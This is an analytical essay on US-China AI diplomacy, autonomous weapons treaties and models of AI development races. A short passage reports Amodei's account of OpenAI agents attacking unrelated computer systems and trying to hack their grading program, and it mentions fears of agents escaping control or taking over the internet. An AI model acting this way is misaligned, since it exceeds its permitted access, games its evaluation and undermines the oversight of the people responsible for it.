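Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later, and both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange planned for November. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) keeps the term AI. The official texts, quoted together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise differ very little.

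The accounts of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November differ more. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would rule out the shot that A's boat fired at 02:07, since no person took part in that decision, but the second probably wouldn't, because one shot from a patrol boat is hardly a major operation.

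Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) supports only part of this. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it doesn't mention military decisions or describe an agreement on this point. The presidents may well have reached the understanding that Bessent described, but so far the evidence comes from only one side. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

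The two governments have put little of this into practice. The September talks took place, but neither side seems to have announced that the incident channel is open or that the separate November exchange went ahead. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), so the American side may count the meeting itself as progress. Five days after the meeting, a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri described the November exchange as still to come that month.

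The channel also lacks basic rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Huxiu adds that the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on what the November talks should cover, proposes a shared definition of major risks, deadlines for reporting them, and consequences for a government that fails to report.

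Consequences would go far beyond what the governments have announced. Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures because they are voluntary and have no enforcement or verification. She doesn't consider them arms control because they don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between the two. This seems right, and it also explains why the governments could agree to them. Trump agreed to the alert system in September while saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

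The word "incident" may cause more trouble than the lack of inspectors, because it could cover events that need different channels. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) gives AI agents that escape control as an example of what the hotline is for. If a company's AI agent breaks into a foreign bank, the two governments may have hours or days to exchange information, and finance officials may be the right people to do it. If two navies have only a minute to respond, their officers need a direct link to each other. The US Treasury led the September talks, and it is unclear whether naval commanders would have access to the new channel.

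### Would anyone answer the hotline?

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a separate US-China military hotline for AI incidents. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), he worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and the other would mistake the response for an attack. The first country could then call to explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Jiang also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they don't use the same words for very different amounts of autonomy.

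Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Each government could adopt this rule alone and would have some reason to, since an attack it never ordered could bring retaliation. But each government's safety would depend just as much on its rival's restraint. Neither government has publicly endorsed Sisson's or Jiang's proposals.

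The record of existing hotlines gives reason to doubt that they would work in a crisis. When a Chinese balloon flew over the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer calls from American officials. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks this is how the Chinese system normally works. She says officials don't want to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A reply after two days would be too late to help in the strait.

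Other hotline messages have arrived in time. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, and the United States sent aircraft from a carrier to investigate. President Johnson used the new hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the aircraft had no other purpose. A's officers would want to send much the same message about their drones at 02:04. But the Soviet Union wasn't jamming the *Liberty*, and leaders had more than a few minutes to think.

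A hotline can be worthwhile even if it rarely works. Suppose a clash would cost each state 10 billion dollars and has a 1% chance of happening each year, for an expected annual loss of 100 million. A hotline that costs each state 5 million a year pays for itself if it prevents one in 20 such clashes. It could do harm if officers trusted it too much. A government might falsely claim that an attack was an accident, or a commander might take silence for guilt when the other side is waiting for orders. These risks justify checking messages against other evidence and practising with the line, but not giving it up. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis.

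Freeman's objection is strongest against relying on a call during the first few minutes. Rules that officers and engineers have settled in peacetime don't depend on a call. If both navies' boats use the same signal for avoiding an obstacle, B's software can recognise it at 02:00 without waiting for Beijing or Washington. The hotline becomes more useful after the first shot, when leaders may have an hour to decide whether to retaliate. The United States and China already have a 2014 memorandum on safe encounters between their ships and aircraft, but they wrote it with crews in mind. Adding signals and safe distances for uncrewed boats would be a modest change, and would probably help the officer at 02:08 more than another general statement about human control.

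## Competition to field autonomous weapons

Rules for encounters at sea can keep two navies' autonomous boats from misreading each other's actions, but each navy still has reason to build more boats and give them more autonomy. Armies face the same pressure. A remotely piloted drone usually needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Suppose jamming stops 70 of every 100 piloted drones but only 30 of every 100 that can find and attack a target by themselves. An army that used only piloted drones would have to launch about 233 to get as many through as a rival that launched 100 autonomous ones.

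An army that gives up autonomous drones avoids accidents with its own, but it loses an advantage in battle and still faces its rival's drones. The rival has no reason to do the same, and may buy more drones because it faces a weaker opponent. If the weapon is useful enough, giving it up alone fails both the incentive test and the sufficiency test.

How much a military loses by forgoing autonomous weapons depends on its alternatives. Both sides in Ukraine fly some drones that a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy can't jam. The cable limits the drone's range and sometimes breaks, but an army that has these drones loses less by forgoing autonomous ones. A warship under attack from several missiles at once has no good alternative to autonomy, because its crew may not have time to approve each shot.

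### Unlawful use, arms competition and spread

Autonomous weapons can cause three harms that need different remedies. One is unlawful use by a state's own forces, such as using a drone that can't recognise a soldier who is surrendering. The state can prevent most of this alone, as it can with other failures of its own military AI.

Another harm is an arms competition, in which rivals field weapons sooner, in larger numbers or with less testing than they would if the other side held back. Even if every weapon complies with the laws of war, two neighbours can spend heavily without becoming safer. Neither can end the competition by stopping alone, so it is a mutual-restraint problem, like the trials of the uncrewed boats.

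The third harm is the spread of these weapons to other states and armed groups. A government can guard its own arsenal and refuse to sell, but this stops the spread only if every other supplier does the same. If five countries make a suitable drone and four refuse to export it, those four lose the sale and the buyer can still get its drones from the fifth.

### Trager's proposal to limit who holds the weapons

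*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) gives three main reasons to regulate autonomous weapons. Weapons that need no operators can be produced in huge numbers and trained to attack together in swarms, which a government could use to terrorise its opponents. Weapons that fight each other have to be unpredictable to the enemy, so their own designers may not be able to predict them either. And if victims can't tell who attacked them, they may take revenge on the wrong group.

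He doubts that anyone can stop the spread of simple, small drones with some AI. The spread of large swarms may be easier to control because building the hardware may take the resources of a large organisation, even though the software is easy to copy. But he thinks this control "cannot be achieved unilaterally". If one powerful supplier lets the technology out, it will spread widely, and weapons and know-how are much harder to take away from people than to withhold.

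Trager expects some powerful states to refuse to give up autonomous weapons or to accept the intrusive monitoring that a ban would need. He argues that chemical and biological weapons were easier to ban because some powerful countries thought they had more effective weapons. He therefore suggests an arrangement like the one for nuclear weapons, in which a few states may develop and even stockpile the technology. These states would have a reason to police the technology's spread, because they would want to protect their special status. States that agreed to do without the weapons would receive security guarantees. Alternatively, states could ban only the simpler weapons that many of them can make, which would also leave the most capable states with a lead worth protecting.

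The proposal gives the states best able to stop the spread a selfish reason to do so, but its guarantees are a weak point. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A country with a well-armed neighbour may now prefer to have its own drones rather than rely on another government's promise.

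The technology has also spread since Trager wrote. Ukraine, which is not a great power, makes millions of small drones a year, and the computer in the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia can be bought on resale markets. It is probably too late to confine small autonomous drones to a few states. Software that coordinates thousands of them in battle may still be scarce enough for Trager's plan to work, but the plan would then depend on guarding code, which he considers the harder part to contain.

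### A wider ban or existing law

Supporters of a wider ban object to letting sensors and software decide whom to kill. They argue that a machine can't understand the value of a life or judge an unfamiliar situation, and that nobody may be answerable when it kills the wrong person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. It would allow others, with limits on their targets and on where and for how long they are used. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to start negotiating a new treaty protocol in November. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also fears that such weapons could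 soon become widely accessible.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia contends existing law governs these weapons, while the United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia also wants any talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Those who think existing law suffices point out that it forbids attacks on civilians whatever weapon an army uses, and that commanders remain responsible for the weapons they deploy. Some add that a precise autonomous weapon could spare civilians whom a frightened soldier would shoot, so a ban could lead to more deaths. Most governments at the November conference replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind.

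The case that existing law is enough is fairly good for unlawful use. A deliberate drone strike on a clinic full of patients is already a crime, although new rules could settle how much human control an attack requires. But the laws of war mostly govern how armies fight, and put few limits on how many weapons a state may build or to whom it may sell them. A wider ban could address all three harms, but the competition would continue unless the main rivals joined.

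### Why some limits on weapons last

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) examined attempts to restrain weapons from ancient times to the present. They conclude that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work.

How much states want to limit a weapon depends on its military value and on how horrible it seems, whether because of the injuries it causes, the civilians it kills or the instability it creates. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but states have been more willing to give up chemical weapons because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective.

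A limit is more likely to work if it meets four conditions:

- It draws a clear line between what it allows and what it forbids.
- Armed forces can keep to it in practice, even during a war.
- States can see whether others are complying.
- Only a few states need to agree.

Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has little or no effect on whether it succeeds. Armies show restraint in wartime mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. A binding treaty may therefore work no better than an informal understanding between two rivals who can watch and punish each other.

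The ban on blinding lasers has most of these advantages. In 1995, governments prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The rule is clear, and armies gave up little because they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it isn't obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed, but the ban has held.

Limits on submarine warfare failed. Between the world wars, governments agreed that a submarine should not normally sink a merchant ship before getting its crew to safety. But a submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to ram or shell, and it had no room for the crew. Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in both world wars, and the United States ordered it against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The rule let navies keep submarines but forbade the most effective way to use them. Scharre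 and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have had a better chance.

A treaty that allowed autonomous drones but required a person to approve every attack could fail in the same way. If a drone can already attack by itself, an army may need only a software change to remove the approval step. The army would be most tempted to make that change once the enemy started jamming its radio links.

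### People, swarms and uninhabited vehicles

Scharre and Lamberth's criteria give different results for different kinds of autonomous weapon. The table shows the results for weapons that select people as targets, large swarms of armed drones, and uncrewed armed vehicles, such as warships.

| | Weapons that target people | Large drone swarms | Uninhabited vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do states want a limit?** | Many do, but soldiers are a common target | Some may, but swarms can overwhelm defences | Few do, because the vehicles keep crews out of danger |
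| **Is the line clear?** | Fairly, though crews ride in tanks and trucks | No, because any number of drones would be arbitrary | Yes if the test is whether a crew is aboard, but not if it is how much the vehicle decides |
| **Could armies comply in war?** | With difficulty against an enemy on foot | With difficulty once a rival attacks in large numbers | Yes for off-limits areas, less so for a ban |
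| **Could others check?** | Hardly, because the difference may be in software | Partly, from factories and exercises | Yes for large ships and aircraft |
| **How many states must agree?** | Many | Fewer, but the number is growing | Few for large warships, many for small boats |

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people most resembles the laser ban, because both restrict what a weapon is for. Scharre and Lamberth think rules about purpose suit new technologies better than rules about technical details, which may soon be out of date. But armies would give up more than they did with lasers. Deen reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has attributed most of a year's casualties in Ukraine to drones. People still pilot most of those drones, so armies could accept the ban more easily now than once they depend on autonomy.

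States could cap the number of drones used in swarms, but such a cap would be much easier to evade than the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign agents could watch, whereas a workshop can assemble small drones in days. Limits on exporting the software that coordinates a swarm may be more practical, if the few states that have the best software agree to them.

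Uninhabited vehicles are poor candidates for a ban because many of them do useful and fairly harmless work, such as clearing mines. States have more to gain from agreeing on how these vehicles should behave near each other, as with the boats in the strait.

### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president called for a new treaty by 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty*, 2024).

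The parties made some progress before that deadline. A group of government experts chaired by the Netherlands had been drafting possible elements of an agreement since 2024, and by September 2026 more than 70 states supported this work as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). That month, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

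The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. The United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference instead told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and left open whether it would be binding. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that Russia had insisted on dropping the words "prohibitions and restrictions".

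The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. The experts now have a deadline for producing a text. But Russia or the United States can still block that text in 2028, so the change of mandate has not made either more likely to accept a limit.

Few governments have openly opposed the effort in UN General Assembly votes. In November 2023, the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). The United States voted in favour, while China, Israel and Iran abstained (*Large majority against killer robots*, 2023). The full Assembly passed another resolution in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15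 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024).

In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and the United States joined Russia in voting against it (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The number in favour rose to 163 in 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). These resolutions are not binding, and voting for one does not commit a state to giving up any weapon. Support has barely changed in four years, so the shift in the American position matters more than the totals.

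China has said it favours banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper, it defined these by several features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a ban that used this definition would not affect most of the competition.

The United States launched the voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Governments that endorse it agree to check that their weapons are lawful, test them, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that acts in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Most of these safeguards are worth adopting whatever other states do, so the declaration may spread good practice and make accidents less likely, but it doesn't limit how many weapons a state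 builds.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of 20 principles. The United States and China were among those that did not, so even voluntary principles have lost support among the states whose restraint would matter most.

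### Treaties without the leading military powers

States that want a binding treaty could negotiate one elsewhere and accept that the leading military powers won't join. States did this with the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines, and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which prohibits most weapons that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

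Both treaties have still reduced harm. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled landmines, which can no longer injure anyone, and in 2023 they finished destroying their declared stocks of cluster munitions. The Landmine Monitor, a research project that tracks the mine treaty, recorded more than 9,000 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. The treaty was not the only reason for that fall, since some wars had ended and donors had paid for clearance. Casualties rose above 6,000 in 2024, largely because of wars in countries such as Myanmar, Syria and Ukraine.

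The treaties also seem to have influenced some states outside them. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and Textron, its last maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016. But Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending it anti-personnel mines in 2024.

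Some states have left weapons bans because they fear Russia, which never joined. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions convention in 2025. By February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, had left the Mine Ban Treaty. They had accepted the mine ban while an invasion seemed unlikely and left when mines looked useful again, as one would expect from Scharre and Lamberth's emphasis on military value.

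Scharre and Lamberth count both bans as largely successful, but they also quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who doubts that a ban can succeed if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. Her doubt applies more to autonomous weapons than to landmines. A landmine often injures people in the country where it lies, years after the fighting, so a government can protect its citizens by clearing its own land, whatever Russia or China does. With autonomous weapons, a government has more to fear from its enemy's drones than from its own, and a treaty that the enemy ignores won't remove that threat.

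A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would do little about the competition between them. It could still bind its members' forces and deter their companies from selling banned weapons. How much it limited the spread of these weapons would depend on which producers joined. None of the seven countries that led the push in Geneva is a leading exporter of armed drones, so persuading a leading exporter such as Turkey to join might do more than adding a dozen states that neither make nor buy them.

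Rauf thinks treaty supporters are increasingly ready to leave the convention if it remains blocked, but expects them to judge the results of the 2027–2028 talks first. If they leave, a ban on weapons that select people as targets would be a better start than a ban on all autonomy. The United States could observe the narrower ban without joining it, much as it long did with the landmine ban, and still keep the automatic guns that defend its ships against missiles.

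## Competition to build the most capable AI

An autonomous drone can only kill people within its range, but an accident with frontier AI could cause damage in every country, including those that had no part in building it. Such an accident could also happen during development, before any government has used the AI. A state that rushes to build the most capable AI therefore endangers itself as well as its rivals. It may rush anyway because it fears what a rival would do with such AI.

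So far the accidents have been small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Amodei competes with OpenAI, but he says Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

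### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

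Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team without rivals would choose full safety, because it would win anyway.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chose full safety, the laggard could overtake it by lowering its own safety to just under 0.7. The laggard's expected payoff would then be almost 0.7, compared with 0.4 if it let the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.5, where the laggard no longer gains by overtaking. The laggard would have to go below 0.2 to win, so its expected payoff would be just under 0.2, compared with 0.2 if it let the leader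 win (0.5 × 0.4). The leader still wins, but with a 50% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

In the full model, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

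| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Same, but five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Same, but enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Same, but maximum capability 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

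Information about capability can raise the danger. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. If it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has more reason to take risks. But learning about rivals can also lower the risk, as in the last row, where it falls from 56% to 42% because some leaders discover that they are far enough ahead to be careful.

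The model is useful for showing which changes would make a race safer, but its percentages are not forecasts. Nobody can measure safety and capability on the same scale, and some precautions may speed a team up, since engineers who understand their AI system can fix it faster.

### What rivals know about each other

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It calls a race decisive if a small advantage in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning. In its formula, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 73% of the time when it is 10. States usually cut more corners in a decisive race, because each gain in speed improves their chance of winning more.

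Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities improves safety. If two states learn they are far apart, they can both take more care, but if they learn they are close, they may sacrifice safety to win. In one simulation with two very hostile states, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than secrecy when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was higher.

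Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War examples. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles, compared with its own 40. By contrast, the Soviet satellite Sputnik was public proof of a small lead in space, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

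These examples show that both false beliefs and accurate news can speed up a race. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a country can build more missiles without building them carelessly. It is also unclear how decisive the AI race is. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, a small lead could grow quickly. In that case, revealing that two countries are nearly level could do harm.

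The danger rises further if the loser's work can also cause a disaster, because each state then benefits less from its own precautions. This fits AI well, since every developer trains and tests new models and could lose control of one.

Knowing that a rival has stopped developing AI is different from knowing how capable its AI is. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed but thought such a deal would be hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models two firms, which it notes could also stand for countries, that must each decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology.

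Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 3% if its rival made no progress. If that work also has a 2% chance of destroying both firms, the firm continues. If the chance is 4%, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by the time the risk outweighs the gain, because each knows the other will stop if it does.

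Two competing AI firms may race until disaster strikes if each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, or if each thinks the other is probably reckless and will never stop. Governments that want to slow a race should therefore care more about detecting a halt quickly than about publishing every new capability. Faster detection doesn't always help, though. When trust is moderate, it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first.

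### Does a state have to race?

Armstrong's scale can also show when racing is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two equal states can each either hold back safely or race, with a probability d of disaster. If both hold back, each has an even chance of winning and expects a payoff of 1 − e/2. A state that races alone is sure to win, but because of the risk of disaster it expects 1 − d. Racing alone is therefore tempting only if d is less than half of e.

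With an enmity of 0.6, each state expects a payoff of 0.7 if both hold back. If racing has a 20% chance of disaster, a state expects 0.8 from racing alone, so it is tempted to break a deal. If the chance is 40%, it expects only 0.6, so it would rather keep the deal. The race is then a stag hunt, and a state will still race if it expects its rival to, because holding back alone doesn't prevent the disaster and only makes its own defeat more likely.

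This explains much of the disagreement among researchers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of coming second can make players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that it is in a state's interest to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. It argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 5% will probably side with the first paper, and one that puts it at 40% with the other two.

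A state can also be wrong about whether its rival is racing. American scientists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared Germany would get one. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to act, later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a similar criticism of American AI policy. It says that in 2021 and 2022 the focus moved from preventing misuse of AI in general to slowing China down, for fear that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". The criticism is fair, because a government can't tell how much risk to accept if it hasn't worked out what it would lose by coming second. But it would go too far to say there is no race, since the heads of two leading companies say competition keeps them from slowing down. Their evidence is about companies, though,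 and a government can restrain its own companies without a rival state's agreement.

### What a leading state can do alone

When several frontier developers are racing within one country, the government can require all of them to run the same tests and wait the same length of time before taking a dangerous step, so that no company falls behind a domestic competitor by being careful. In Armstrong's model, reducing the number of teams from five to two lowers the risk from 67% to 42% when enmity is 1, the maximum capability is 2, and every team's capability is known to all.

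The United States has so far relied mainly on companies' promises. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Good audits may catch careless mistakes, but they don't remove a company's incentive to move faster than the others.

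Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, instead wants legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei's company would benefit if its competitors had to follow rules it already accepts, but that doesn't make the rules a bad idea.

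A leading state has good reason to pay for guards, background checks and secure networks at its AI laboratories, whatever its rival does, because a spy who copies a trained model can wipe out a lead that cost billions of dollars. Testing models also benefits the state that does it, because a model that escapes control may well attack networks at home first. But these measures are not sufficient, as they would not protect the leader from an accident in a rival's laboratory.

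Slowing down alone is harder to justify, and the case for it depends on the size of the country's lead. Suppose a country is eight months ahead, each generation of AI takes six months to build, and the country adds two months to each generation for safety work. If its rival doesn't wait, the lead shrinks by two months with each generation and disappears after four. A country that is only two months ahead would lose its lead after one such wait. The lead shrinks more slowly if the rival makes progress mainly by copying the leader, because the rival then slows down too.

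A large lead does not always make a race safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard won't use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version, which found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A state far behind a bitter enemy may see no safe way to win and decide to gamble. A leader therefore has reason to reassure its rival as well as to stay ahead of it.

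### Agreeing to slow down

An international agreement could limit the size of training runs, require a wait between generations of models, or restrict the use of AI to build better AI. Support for such limits grew in 2026. The American think tank IFP reports that in July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to prepare for international coordination on the pace of automated AI research. IFP recommends using the government's AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures.

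In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Second, democratic countries and their companies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He doesn't insist on this order. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed the call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed.

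Amodei rejects a full pause in AI development because he thinks it is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that coordination among democracies isn't enough if the risks are as large as he says, and proposes a United Nations process on verification. The institute is right about the accident risk, since a coalition can't prevent a disaster in a laboratory outside it. But the coalition could still be a useful start, because it would reduce the number of developers racing one another and test the rules before anyone has to negotiate them with China.

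Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks safety cooperation with China. This makes a bargain harder, because China would have to accept a limit on its progress while the United States worked to keep it behind. China might accept anyway if it thought an accident likely enough, but would probably ask for something in return, such as access to some chips or the benefits of American AI.

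Such offers have precedents. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the organisations that oversee nuclear technology and chemical weapons also help their members with peaceful uses. Sharing benefits could also reduce hostility, because a state loses less when its rival wins.

An agreement also needs a way to detect cheating. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining a treaty that banned them but had no inspections that might have caught the violation. The United States later rejected a plan to verify that treaty because it wanted to protect companies' secrets. AI companies would similarly worry about inspectors seeing their code.

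### Denying rivals chips and models

A leading state can instead try to keep its rivals from catching up. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that algorithms and data are easy to copy, but chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make. The United States therefore introduced broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

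Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls as well as a security argument for them.

A lead in compute has not produced an equally secure lead in models. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by only some months. One of them is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October. It led the open-weight models on an independent index in early December, as Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

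Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps explain why the gap between American and Chinese models is not larger. It lets a developer acquire some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all the work. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials have defended the practice as a standard technique.

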